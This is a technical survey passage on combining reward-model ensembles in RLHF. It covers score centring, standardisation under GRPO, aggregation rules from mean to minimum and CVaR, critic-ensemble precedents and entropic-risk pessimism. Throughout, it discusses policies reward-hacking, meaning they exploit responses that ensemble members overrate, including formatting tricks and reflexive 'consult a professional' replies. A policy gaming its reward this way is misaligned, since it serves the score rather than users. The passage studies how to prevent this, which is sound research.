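Here y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and η is 0.01. The paper prints the penalty with a plus sign in a quantity to be maximised. This must be a slip, because the stated aim is to push the sum of the two scores towards zero. The comparisons determine the difference between the scores and the penalty determines their sum, which leaves no arbitrary constant to add to both. Member 2's scores of 5.0 and 4.2 would have a penalty of 0.01 × 9.2², or 0.85, while scores of 0.4 and −0.4 predict the same preference with no penalty.

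The penalty acts only on training prompts, so the offsets on new prompts are small only if the centring generalises. It also treats all pairs alike, so if the data contain a pair of excellent responses and a pair of poor ones for the same prompt, it pulls the two pairs' scores together, though at η = 0.01 the effect should be slight. The penalty also does not equalise the spread of the members' scores.

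Published reward models may have been trained without this penalty. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, a guide to the company's TRL training library, recommends the same coefficient of 0.01, but the library leaves the penalty off by default. Developers who build an ensemble from published models should therefore expect to correct the scores afterwards.

Models trained on absolute labels don't need the penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their factuality models on texts labelled one at a time, which gives each score a definite meaning, so they combined the scores without adjustment.

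### Rescaling trained members

The simplest correction after training is to standardise each member on a held-out set of responses. Afrin and Shihab subtract the member's average score on this set and divide by the standard deviation of its scores. They keep the set separate from the data used for training, search and final evaluation. Standardising removes a member's overall offset but not the part that varies by prompt. Suppose member 1's held-out average is 1.2, member 2's is 3.0, and both standard deviations are 1. Member 1's scores for A and B become −0.2 and 0.2, and member 2's become 2.0 and 1.2. Member 1's score is the lower one for both responses, so the minimum still favours B.

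Dividing each member's scores by their overall standard deviation can create a difference in spread where there was none. Suppose two members' scores both vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 among responses to the same prompt, but one member also has prompt offsets with a standard deviation of 2. Its overall standard deviation is √(0.25 + 4), or about 2.06. After division, it has only about a quarter of the other member's influence on which response wins. It is safer to centre the held-out scores by prompt before calculating the standard deviation.

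Centring each member's scores by subtracting its average for the prompt removes C(x) directly. This requires several responses to each prompt, which best-of-n sampling already provides. With few responses, one extreme score can distort the average. If a member's score for one response in a group of four is 8 points too high, its average rises by 2 and its centred scores for the other three fall by 2. That member alone may then set the ensemble minimum for those three. Subtracting the median instead is more robust. Centring also erases any real difference in response quality between prompts. Members trained on absolute labels therefore lose information, but members trained on comparisons lose nothing reliable, because their training never determined those differences.

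A more flexible remedy is to learn a function for each member that maps its scores to a common target, such as the probability that an answer is correct. The function is monotone, so it never reverses the member's ranking. Isotonic regression, which Afrin and Shihab suggest for this, fits a non-decreasing step function. The calibrated scores are then comparable across members, even if one member's raw scores bunch together at the top of its range. But the method needs labels for the target, and responses on the same step become ties. The function is usually flat above the highest score in the calibration data. This limits the reward for extreme scores, which may slow over-optimisation, but it also removes any incentive for real improvement there. Prompt offsets are a problem here too, because a raw score of 4 could be good for one prompt and poor for another, so centring should come first.

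Good agreement with labels across a whole dataset doesn't show that calibration has worked within each prompt. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2026 study by Eddie Landesberg of 5,000 prompts with four responses each, in which a judge's overall correlation with the labels badly overstated its ability to pick the best response, because the correlation mostly reflected differences between prompts.

Converting scores to ranks requires no labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GOPO, a method that replaces the scores in a group with their ranks, on the grounds that only the order of a reward model's scores is trustworthy. Differences in the members' offsets and spreads don't affect the ranks. However, scores of 0, 0.1 and 5 become 1, 2 and 3, so a trivial gap counts as much as a large one. Afrin and Shihab warn that converting scores to ranks does not by itself justify adding them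 across members. The argument for ranks also seems too strong, because differences between Bradley-Terry scores can be read as log-odds, even if overconfident members exaggerate them.

### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, compare each response with a reference response to the same prompt. The transformed reward is

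u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

where r_ref(x) is the reference's score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Under the Bradley-Terry model, u is the logarithm of the probability that a judge prefers y to the reference. The subtraction cancels C(x). The log-sigmoid curve is nearly a straight line well below the reference and nearly flat well above it. Raising a response from 5 points below the reference to 4 below increases u by 0.99, while going from 4 above to 5 above adds only 0.01.

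The transformation weakens the incentive to chase very high scores, where reward models are least reliable. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another does so 99.9% of the time. With a KL coefficient of 1, optimising the raw reward multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10. With the transformed reward, the factor is 1.01.

The transformation also changes what a sum means. Suppose response C beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two rewards, and response D does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The sums of their raw scores are equal, because D's excellent score makes up for its poor one. Adding the transformed rewards is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for C and 0.45 for D. If the two judgements are independent, these are the probabilities that each response beats the reference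 on both rewards.

Wang and colleagues designed this transformation for separate qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Ensemble members trained on the same comparisons are not independent, so the product is not a real probability for them. The sum should still be more cautious than a plain mean, because a high score from one member cannot fully offset a low one from another, but it doesn't correct for differences in the members' spread. With member 1's centred scores for A and B multiplied by five and a reference score of 0, the transformed sums are −1.83 for A and −1.23 for B, so B still scores higher.

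The team trained a small PaLM 2 policy with PPO, using reward models with 220 million parameters. At every KL divergence, the transformed reward gave higher win rates over the starting model than the raw reward did. The policy also relied less on two tricks, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. Both parts of the transformation were necessary. Centring alone changed nothing, as theory predicts for a single reward model, and applying the log-sigmoid without centring gave worse results than the raw reward.

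The reference is an extra setting to choose. If it is too low, the reward flattens out before the responses are good. If it is too high, the transformation has almost no effect. For helpfulness, the team used the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. To avoid drawing new samples for every reference, they trained two small models to predict the mean and standard deviation of those scores, using 64 sampled responses per prompt. When rewards are combined, the references also implicitly weight them. The team notes that a lower reference for one reward makes it saturate sooner and shifts the emphasis to the others.

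### Standardising before or after combining

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used alternative to PPO, has reward standardisation built in. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and converts each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely. As *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) observes, GRPO therefore does not need a common scale across prompts. But an ensemble also needs a common scale across its members, and whether GRPO provides one depends on whether standardisation happens before or after the members' scores are combined.

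The table shows a group of three responses, with the mean as the aggregation rule.

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Advantage, combining first | Mean of standardised scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 1.0 | −1.27 | −0.15 |
| F | 6 | 0.0 | 1.17 | −0.08 |
| G | 3 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

Combining the scores before standardising them strongly encourages F because member 1's scores vary over a much wider range than member 2's, even though member 2 scores F the lowest of the three responses. Standardising each member's scores first slightly discourages F and favours G, which both members score at or above their own averages.

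Combining scores before standardising them is even worse with the minimum. In the example with responses A and B, GRPO would turn the raw minimums of 1.0 and 1.4 into advantages of −1 and 1, favouring B. Standardising afterwards cannot recover member 2's scores, because the minimum has already discarded them.

According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation, TRL by default adds the weighted rewards and then normalises the sum, with an option to normalise each reward before adding. If a developer supplies the ensemble members as separate reward functions and keeps the default, the member whose scores have the widest spread has the most influence.

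In experiments on combining different rewards, standardising first has generally worked better. In Ichihara and colleagues' translation task, GPT-4o mini chose the Llama policy's output over the starting model's 35.6% of the time when the team combined the rewards first, and 68.8% when they standardised first. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders on tool use, mathematics and coding. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, standardising first raised tool-use accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. With three coding rewards, the share of tests passed was about the same for both orders, but standardising first reduced bugs and overlong answers.

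Standardising each member's scores before combining them discards the size of its preferences, because the scores are divided by the group's standard deviation. With only two responses, every member that has a preference gives one response −1 and the other 1. A and B then tie under both the mean and the minimum, although member 2's preference for A was twice as large as member 1's for B. In larger groups, a member whose scores differ by a hundredth of a point gets as much influence as one whose scores differ by several points. The developer may want this if the rewards measure separate qualities, but it is more of a problem in an ensemble, where tiny differences in score may be noise rather than real differences between the responses. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) makes the related point that normalising each reward before adding them still implicitly chooses weights.

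The same division causes problems when GRPO applies it to the combined reward. According to *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), which subtracts a group mean without dividing, the division biases training towards prompts on which rewards vary little. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) criticises the calculation for treating every reward in the group as equally reliable. But removing the division can also fail. When Liu and colleagues combined the rewards first and then left out the division, their tool-use model never learned the required format and scored 0% on it.

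For most ensembles, the best compromise is probably to centre each member's scores within the group, then divide them by a fixed standard deviation for that member, calculated from prompt-centred scores on held-out data. This removes prompt offsets and equalises the members' typical influence while keeping near-ties close. With a fixed standard deviation of 0.5, a gap of 0.01 becomes 0.02, whereas standardising within a group of two would turn it into 2. None of these studies tested this method on a reward-model ensemble. GRPO's own division could still magnify a near-tie in the combined reward, but developers can reduce this effect with TRL's option to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

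## Combining the scores by mean, median, minimum or quantile

Once the members' scores are on one scale, an aggregation rule can combine them into a single number. Overestimates are the main danger, because optimisation favours the responses that receive them. But a rule that guards against overestimates usually gives more influence to members that underrate good responses, which also lowers quality.

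### The rules and a worked example

Suppose five ensemble members score two responses, A and B, to the same prompt. Four strongly prefer B, but the fifth gives it a very low score.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Response B | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.4 | −0.5 |

In the next table, s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ s₅ are a response's scores in ascending order, m is their mean, and v is their variance (the average squared distance from m). The response that ranks first under each rule is in bold.

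| Rule | Formula for five members | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | m = (s₁ + … + s₅)/5 | 2.00 | **2.80** |
| Median | s₃ | 2.00 | **3.50** |
| 25% quantile | s₂ | 2.00 | **3.40** |
| 10% quantile | s₁ + 0.4(s₂ − s₁) | **1.94** | 1.06 |
| Minimum | s₁ | **1.90** | −0.50 |
| Average of the lowest 40% | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | **1.95** | 1.45 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | m − √v | **1.94** | 1.14 |
| Mean minus half the variance | m − v/2 | **2.00** | 1.42 |

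For k members, the quantile at level τ is the score at position 1 + (k − 1)τ in the sorted list. If the position is not a whole number, the usual convention is to interpolate between the two neighbouring scores. With five members, the 10% quantile is at position 1.4, which is 40% of the way from the lowest score to the second lowest.

The average of the lowest fraction of the scores is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR) in finance and robust control. If that fraction isn't a whole number of members, the last member's score gets partial weight.

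The penalty rules score a response as m − β√v or m − λv, where m and v are the mean and variance of the ensemble's scores, and β and λ set the strength of the penalty. The variance version is usually called *uncertainty-weighted optimisation*, and taking the minimum is usually called *worst-case optimisation*.

The result also depends on each rule's setting. A wins if the quantile level is below about 16%, if the CVaR fraction is below about 53%, if β is above 0.50, or if λ is above 0.29.

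### What the mean lets through

The mean reduces independent errors but lets any one member shift the combined score without limit. If member 1's score for A rose from 2.1 to 7.0, A's mean would rise from 2.00 to 2.98 and overtake B's, even with every other score unchanged. A policy can exploit this by finding responses that one member greatly overrates. Coste and colleagues therefore do not class the mean as a conservative rule.

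With 25% of the training labels flipped, the variance between the members' scores grew about 2.5 times during PPO training on the mean, as the policy moved towards responses on which the members disagree. With a variance penalty of λ = 0.1, the variance grew only about 20%.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives the strongest argument for averaging. If the members' errors average to zero, the true reward of a policy trained on the mean approaches the best achievable value as members are added. The gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of members, so quadrupling the ensemble halves the bound on the gap. If the members share a bias, training instead converges to the policy that is best under the biased mean.

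Averaging has failed even with members from different model families. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families judged solutions to school maths problems. The reward was the average log-probability they assigned to the answer "Yes". Accuracy improved at first, then declined with longer training while the average reward kept rising. This was a weak ensemble, because one of the four judges was the model being trained and none was a dedicated reward model. The average also does not show whether the policy had fooled all four judges or only some.

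### What the minimum, median and quantiles let through

The minimum, the median and the 25% quantile of five scores are each a single score from the sorted list. The j-th lowest of k scores can exceed the true value only if at least k − j + 1 members overrate the response, and can fall below the true value only if at least j members underrate the response. Moving from the median towards the minimum therefore protects more against overestimates and less against underestimates.

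The minimum is too high only when every member overrates the response, so a policy can still exploit errors that all the members share. Coste and colleagues list as a major advantage that the minimum has no setting to tune. Ahmed and colleagues chose the minimum for their three heads because it was simpler than a penalty and, in their view, dealt better with epistemic uncertainty.

The minimum also works in training without a separate reward model. In DPO, the implicit reward for a response is the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several such policies on different parts of the data, centres their implicit rewards for each prompt and takes the lowest.

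The weakness of the minimum is that a single low score decides the result. If one member underrates a whole class of good responses, the policy learns to avoid them. If a broken member's scores have a very wide spread, many of the minimums come from that member, and the policy optimises against its noise. A high minimum also doesn't guarantee quality. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) combined rewards for different qualities, and the minimum collapsed along with the sum and other standard rules when models were rewarded for correct and brief answers.

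The median of five scores ignores up to two errors in either direction. A policy can exploit it by finding responses that three members overrate, even if the other two give them extremely low scores. To exploit the 25% quantile, a policy must find responses that four members overrate. This quantile still ignores one low score, so B's would be 3.4 even if member 5 had scored B at −50.

A quantile shows where the low tail begins but not how bad the outcomes in it are, which is dangerous if they are rare but catastrophic. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) object to quantiles for this reason in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. They prefer CVaR, which averages the scores in the tail and so reflects how low they are. If member 5's score for B fell from −0.5 to −5, the average of B's two lowest scores would drop from 1.45 to −0.80.

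With five members, CVaR can be the average of the lowest two scores, which gives a broken member's low score the same weight as the other score in the average. It blocks overestimates well, because three inflated scores have no effect on that average. If four scores are inflated, half of the second-lowest member's overestimate enters the average.

### What the spread penalties let through

*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) calls m − β√v the lower confidence bound. To see what it blocks, suppose all the members agree on a response, and then a share p of them starts to overrate it by an amount e. The mean rises by pe and the standard deviation by e√(p(1 − p)), so the combined score rises only if

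p > β² / (1 + β²)

With β = 1, the policy must exploit errors in more than half of the members, as with the median of an odd number of scores. With β = 2, it must exploit errors in more than 80% of them, which means all five in an ensemble of five.

A variance penalty is weaker against small overestimates because squaring shrinks small differences. With λ = 0.5, if one of five otherwise agreeing members overrates a response by e, the combined score changes by 0.2e − 0.08e². This change is positive for e below 2.5 and peaks at 0.125 when e = 1.25. A policy can therefore increase its reward by producing responses that a single member modestly overrates, while overestimates above 2.5 lower its reward.

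Both penalties can also lower the combined score when one member's score is unusually high. When member 1's score for A rises from 2.1 to 7.0, the mean minus the standard deviation falls from 1.94 to 0.97, which is below every member's score. The same fall occurs even if member 1 has correctly detected a strength that the others missed. Under the rules based on sorted scores, the combined score cannot fall when a member's score rises.

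In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out that a strong variance penalty can push the combined score below the lowest member's score, which no weighting of the members could produce. For B, this happens once λ exceeds about 1.2. They derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from one formula. In *RVPO*, Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) apply a soft minimum to separate reward signals. When the signals are close together, this soft minimum is also approximately the mean minus a variance penalty.

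The variance penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. With λ = 0.2, B beats A by 2.25 to 2.00. Doubling every score doubles the means but quadruples the variances, so A wins by 4.00 to 3.39. Developers therefore need to choose λ again whenever they rescale the scores. The other rules in the table would make the same choices after doubling.

### When one member disagrees

Member 5 may have given B a low score because it is the only member to penalise a serious fault, such as an invented citation. In that case A is the better response, and the mean, the median and the 25% quantile all wrongly score B higher. Or member 5 may be broken. The other four members' scores average 3.63 for B and 2.00 for A, so the minimum and the other cautious rules would then lose about 1.6 points of quality by choosing A.

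The five scores for B are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only those scores must make the same choice in both. The best choice depends on how likely member 5 is to be right. Suppose B is truly worth −0.5 if member 5 is right and 3.63 if it is broken, while A is worth 2.00 either way. B then has the higher expected value if the probability that member 5 is right is below 39%. The mean gives each member a weight of 20%, so using it amounts to assuming that this probability is 20%.

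Other responses can improve this estimate. Member 5 gave A the same score as two other members and was within 0.1 of the rest, which suggests it is not broken in general, although it could still fail on a particular kind of response. Its record on labelled responses would be more informative.

The fifth member's low score deserves more weight when there has been more optimisation. Four high scores are good evidence of quality if B is one of two ordinary samples. But if B came first among thousands of candidates ranked by mean score, it may have been selected because four members overrate it.

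How well a rule works across many responses depends on how often each situation occurs. Suppose each member independently gives a very low score to 30% of faulty responses and, by mistake, to 2% of good ones. The next table shows how often the combined score of five members is also very low.

| Combined score | Members that must give a very low score | Faulty responses caught | Good responses wrongly rejected |
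|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 1 | 83% | 9.6% |
| 25% quantile | 2 | 47% | 0.4% |
| Median | 3 | 16% | Under 0.01% |

The 25% quantile may be a good compromise if faults are rare and false alarms only make the policy miss some good responses, but the minimum's extra false alarms may be worth accepting if a single faulty response could do great harm. The minimum would probably catch fewer faults in practice than in the table, because the errors of real ensemble members are correlated.

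### What changes with the number of members

With five members, the 25% quantile is the second-lowest score. At any lower level, the quantile is a weighted average of the two lowest scores. The 10% quantile gives the lowest score a weight of 60%, so a single broken member can still distort the result. If member 5 had scored B at −50, B's 10% quantile would be −28.6. With k members, the lowest score gets no weight only if the level is at least 1/(k − 1), which requires at least 11 members for the 10% quantile and 21 for the 5% quantile.

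Software conventions can also change the result. By default, NumPy and PyTorch interpolate as described above and give 25% quantiles of 2.0 for A and 3.4 for B, so B wins. Python's built-in statistics module uses position (k + 1)τ by default, which is 1.5 here, and gives 1.95 for A and 1.45 for B, so A wins. With an even number of members, NumPy's median averages the two middle scores, while PyTorch's is the lower of the two.

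The libraries also calculate the spread differently by default. NumPy divides the sum of squared distances from the mean by k, and PyTorch divides it by k − 1. If B's score is the mean minus half the variance, it is 1.42 with NumPy's default and 1.07 with PyTorch's. These differences are small in a large ensemble but can change the ranking in an ensemble of five, so a paper should state which convention it uses.

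The minimum depends on the number of members, because adding a member can lower it but never raise it. The next table shows how far each combined score is from the mean on average, in standard deviations. It assumes that the members' scores for a response are independent draws from a normal distribution.

| Members | Minimum | 10% quantile | 25% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.85 | −0.68 | −0.42 |
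| 5 | −1.16 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 10 | −1.54 | −1.06 | −0.59 |
| Very many | No limit | −1.28 | −0.67 |

A quantile also falls somewhat as members are added, because interpolation in a small ensemble pulls it towards the centre. But it approaches a fixed value, while the minimum keeps falling. A developer who uses the minimum and increases the ensemble from three members to ten almost doubles the average deduction for disagreement, perhaps unintentionally. Using the same quantile level makes ensembles of different sizes more comparable.

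The minimum is also a noisier summary than the mean. If five members have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the combined score is 0.67 for the minimum, 0.54 for the median and 0.45 for the mean.

### Precedents in reinforcement learning

Several of these rules come from work on robots and games, where they are used to combine critics instead of reward models. A critic is a network that estimates the total reward that will follow an action in a given situation. Its training target for an action is the immediate reward plus its own estimate for the next step. If the policy chooses actions whose value the critic overestimates, the error enters the target and spreads to the estimates for earlier actions.

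Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, train two critics, Q₁ and Q₂, and use the lower estimate:

target = reward + γ × min(Q₁, Q₂)

Here γ is a discount factor, usually slightly below 1. The method, TD3, outperformed the best existing methods on all seven simulated control tasks in its evaluation.

"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" argues that taking the minimum of two value estimates may cause underestimates, but that these are far less harmful than overestimates. A policy avoids actions whose values are underestimated, so those errors spread less. The minimum also tends to be lower where the estimates vary more, which steers the policy towards actions whose values are better known.

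This argument applies only partly to reward models. A reward model is not trained on its own scores during policy optimisation, so overestimates do not build up in the same way. Optimisation still pushes the policy towards overrated responses and away from underrated ones, but when the reward models are frozen, no new data correct either error.

Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, extended the minimum to N critics and calculated how many are needed. They assumed that M actions are equally good and that each estimate has an independent error spread evenly between −τ and τ. The expected error of the highest minimum is then

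τ(1 − 2t), where t = M! / [(1 + 1/N)(2 + 1/N) … (M + 1/N)]

Without the discount factor, the expected error with eight actions is 0.78τ for one critic, 0.40τ for two, 0.13τ for three and −0.06τ for four.

The same formula applies to best-of-n with the minimum as the aggregation rule, with responses in place of actions and reward models in place of critics. Removing the average overestimate takes four members for eight equally good responses and about seven for 64. The number of members needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of responses, but only if the errors are bounded and independent. A combined score that is right on average can still rank the responses badly.

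Lan and colleagues also showed that underestimates can be harmful. In their toy problem, one choice led to actions with very noisy rewards. When these actions were good on average, ordinary Q-learning, which overrates noisy actions, learned to choose them fastest, but when they were bad on average, methods that underrate them learned faster.

Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020) criticise the minimum in *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*. They call it coarse because the degree of caution depends on the number of critics, which must be a whole number, and wasteful because it ignores every estimate except the lowest.

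Their method, truncated quantile critics, uses critics that each estimate 25 quantiles of the total future reward. For each training target, it

1. pools the estimates from all five critics, which gives 125 numbers
2. sorts them and drops the highest, typically ten
3. averages the remaining 115.

Pooling the critics' estimates before dropping the highest ones matters if one critic is badly wrong. When its estimates are far too high, they fill the top of the pooled list and are dropped first, whereas dropping two from each critic would leave most of them in place. In the team's tests, pooling first worked better on a simulated humanoid, while dropping first seemed better on a simpler walking robot.

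The method beat TD3 and two other strong methods on all five main tasks. On the humanoid task, its average score was 9,540, compared with 7,760 for the next best method. The best number of estimates to drop per critic was five on one task, zero on another and two on the other three. Because the best number varies by task, *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) looks for ways to set such numbers automatically.

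The method's target is the average of the lowest 92% of the estimates, a mild form of CVaR, rather than a low quantile as its name might suggest. It is therefore better evidence for dropping a few high scores than for using the 10% or 25% quantile. With five reward models that each give one score, the closest equivalent is to drop the highest score and average the other four. This gives 1.98 for A and 2.50 for B, which leads to the same choice as the mean. The spread of the critics' quantiles also reflects chance variation in future rewards, while the spread of the reward models' scores reflects only differences between the models.

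### How much testing quantiles have had

A short literature search in December 2026 found no experiment that used a low quantile of separate reward models' scores, between the minimum and the median, to select responses or train a policy. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the mean, the median, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation in best-of-n. They found only small differences, with the mean usually at or near the top. With five members, the 25% quantile lies between the minimum and the median, so it would probably have performed similarly. The six rules in Afrin and Shihab's 2026 audit did not include a quantile. Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR as a robust alternative for heavy-tailed score distributions, but only as future work.

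*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) uses quantiles to train one reward model that estimates the distribution of possible scores for a response. Its results don't show how well taking a quantile of the scores from separately trained reward models would work.

The closest evidence for CVaR comes from control tasks with uncertain reward functions. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) reports that balancing the average return against CVaR worked better overall than existing methods that optimised for the worst case or ignored risk. Javed and colleagues extended the approach to larger problems. They calculated a policy's average return under each candidate reward function, then applied CVaR to those averages.

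Taking the minimum of the members' average scores for a policy is less cautious than taking the minimum for each response. Suppose one member scores a policy's two responses at 0 and 4, and another scores them at 4 and 0. Both members' averages are 2, so the policy's lowest average is also 2. But the minimum for each response is 0, so a policy trained on it would receive a reward of 0 for both.

The case for the 25% quantile therefore rests on its statistical properties. With five members, it is the second-lowest score, so it is robust to one broken member and becomes too high only if at least four members overestimate. Its level also stays fairly stable as the ensemble grows. Developers can test it with little extra effort, because it uses the same member scores as the mean or minimum.

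## Deciding how pessimistic the combined score should be

In the previous section's example, all five members score response A at about 2.0. Four score response B between 3.4 and 4.0, but the fifth scores it −0.5, so B ranks above A under a mild penalty for disagreement and below it under a strong one. Developers can tune the penalty by trial and error, but this requires labelled responses like those the policy will eventually write, which they don't have when training starts. They can also set it theoretically, either by assuming an adversary picks the worst plausible reward or by calculating a lower confidence bound from the preference data.

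### The worst plausible reward

Hahami and colleagues treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with a probability distribution p. For an ensemble of k members, p gives each member's score a probability of 1/k. An imaginary adversary replaces these with other probabilities q₁, …, qₖ to make the expected reward as low as possible, but pays a price β for each nat of KL divergence between q and p. If sᵢ is member i's score, the effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

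r̃ = minimum over q of [Σ qᵢsᵢ + β Σ qᵢ log(k qᵢ)]

The solution takes four steps:

1. Set the derivative with respect to each qᵢ to zero, using a multiplier ν to keep the probabilities summing to one. This gives sᵢ + β(log(k qᵢ) + 1) − ν = 0.
2. Solve for qᵢ, which is proportional to e^(−sᵢ/β). If Z is the average of e^(−sᵢ/β) over the members, then k qᵢ = e^(−sᵢ/β)/Z.
3. Take logarithms and multiply by β, which gives β log(k qᵢ) = −sᵢ − β log Z.
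4. Substitute this into the total. The scores cancel, leaving r̃ = −β log Z.

For any distribution of rewards, the result is

r̃ = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

Economists call this quantity entropic risk. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the guaranteed sum of money that someone with an exponential utility function would value as much as a gamble.

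When β is large, e^(−s/β) is close to 1 − s/β, so Z is close to 1 − m/β, where m is the mean, and r̃ approaches m. When β is small, the lowest score dominates Z. The effective reward always lies between the minimum and the minimum plus β log k, so it approaches the minimum as β goes to zero. If the rewards follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean m and variance v, then E[e^(−r/β)] = e^(−m/β + v/(2β²)), and the effective reward is exactly

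r̃ = m − v/(2β)

This is the variance penalty of uncertainty-weighted optimisation, with λ = 1/(2β).

The next table applies both formulas to B. A's effective reward stays within 0.01 of 2.00 for every β from 0.25 upwards.

| β | B's exact effective reward | Gaussian shortcut | Adversary's probability for member 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 2.80 | 2.80 | 20% |
| 10 | 2.65 | 2.66 | 27% |
| 2 | 1.89 | 2.11 | 66% |
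| 1 | 1.05 | 1.42 | 94% |
| 0.25 | −0.10 | −2.73 | Almost 100% |
| Near 0 | −0.50 | No lower limit | 100% |

At β = 1, the adversary puts 94% of the probability on member 5, which lowers B's expected reward to −0.25. Adding the adversary's penalty of 1.29 gives a total of about 1.05, so the ensemble rejects B. At β = 10, it accepts B. The decision changes at a β of about 2.2.

The Gaussian shortcut is inaccurate here because one very low score skews the distribution. At β = 2 it is too lenient and accepts B, which the exact formula rejects. Below about β = 0.6 it is too harsh, and at β = 0.25 it gives −2.7, well below every member's score. (Hahami and colleagues divide by k − 1 when they calculate the variance, which would make this −4.1.) Correcting for skewness gives almost the exact answer at β = 10, but at β = 1 it overshoots to 0.31.

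Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the shortcut as the default for small ensembles, because the shape of a distribution is hard to estimate from a handful of scores. The exact formula looks like the better default because, unlike the spread penalties, it always stays within the range of the members' scores and never falls when one of them rises. However, it tends to be too optimistic with few members, because a small sample often misses the low tail. At small β, one broken member can also decide the result, as with the minimum.

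### How far to trust the formula

Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's β equal to the policy's KL coefficient, which leaves no separate penalty to tune. This makes some sense, because a policy with a small KL coefficient can move a long way from its starting model, and more pessimism is probably wise there. But the KL coefficient limits how far the policy moves, while the adversary's β expresses how wrong the reward models might be, and nothing in the mathematics requires the two to be equal. Hahami and colleagues say they tie them for simplicity, and suggest cβ, where c is a constant, as a more general coefficient for the adversary. Developers would then have to tune c.

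The tie can also produce extreme penalties. With a KL coefficient of 0.1 and five members, the exact effective reward is at most 0.16 above the minimum, so the developer is in effect using worst-case optimisation. The shortcut's λ would be 5, which is 50 times the value Coste and colleagues used in the noisy-label experiment, and B's score would be −11.

The variance estimate is also unreliable in a small ensemble. For normally distributed scores, the relative standard error of a variance estimated from k members is √(2/(k − 1)), which is 71% for five members. At β = 1, B's penalty is 1.73 with the k − 1 convention. An error of that size could move B's combined score as low as −0.15 or as high as 2.29, so chance could decide whether B beats A. Reducing the relative standard error to 20% would take 51 members.

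The members' scores must also reflect real uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues point out that the usual training labels record only which response won, so a judge's 51% preference looks the same as a 99% one. They suggest training on stated confidence instead, with a loss such as the Brier score (the squared error of a predicted probability). Even then, the adversary can only reweight the members' scores, so it cannot correct an error they all share.

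The paper has no experiments. It explains the success of variance penalties by suggesting that real ensembles' scores are fairly symmetric with a single peak. That may be true of typical responses, but pessimism matters most for responses like B. The formula includes the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty as special cases, so it is compatible with almost any experimental ranking of the three, and those rankings are weak evidence for it.

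### When uncertainty should raise the reward

Reversing the sign of β gives an optimistic effective reward, β log E[e^(r/β)], which is never below the mean. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) shows that entropic risk ranges from the lowest possible reward to the highest as its parameter varies. For B at β = 1, the optimistic reward is 3.43. The Gaussian version, m + v/(2β), is 4.18, which is higher than any member's score.

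Hahami and colleagues derive the optimistic version by shifting the rewards so that the highest is zero, then assuming that a response with reward r is optimal with probability e^(r/β). They average this probability over the uncertain reward and use the starting model as a Bayesian prior. They call the result Bayesian-optimal under that assumption, but the optimism comes from the exponential. A policy that maximised expected reward minus a KL penalty would use the mean.

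Optimism makes sense when someone will check the uncertain responses. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual division, with optimism recommended while an agent can still collect data and pessimism when the data are fixed. Human judges can correct an overrated response by labelling it, but if the reward models are frozen, the policy learns the mistake. Optimism also helps to find good responses that the policy rarely writes, because ordinary sampling may never produce them, as *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out.

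The same measure of uncertainty can be used as a penalty or as a bonus for exploration. *From Curiosity to Caution* takes a prediction error that researchers had used as a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations and subtracts it from the reward in best-of-n. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) instead adds an uncertainty bonus to the reward. In each round, its algorithm collects a preference between one response from the current policy and one from the previous policy, refits the reward model, and adds the bonus before updating the policy.

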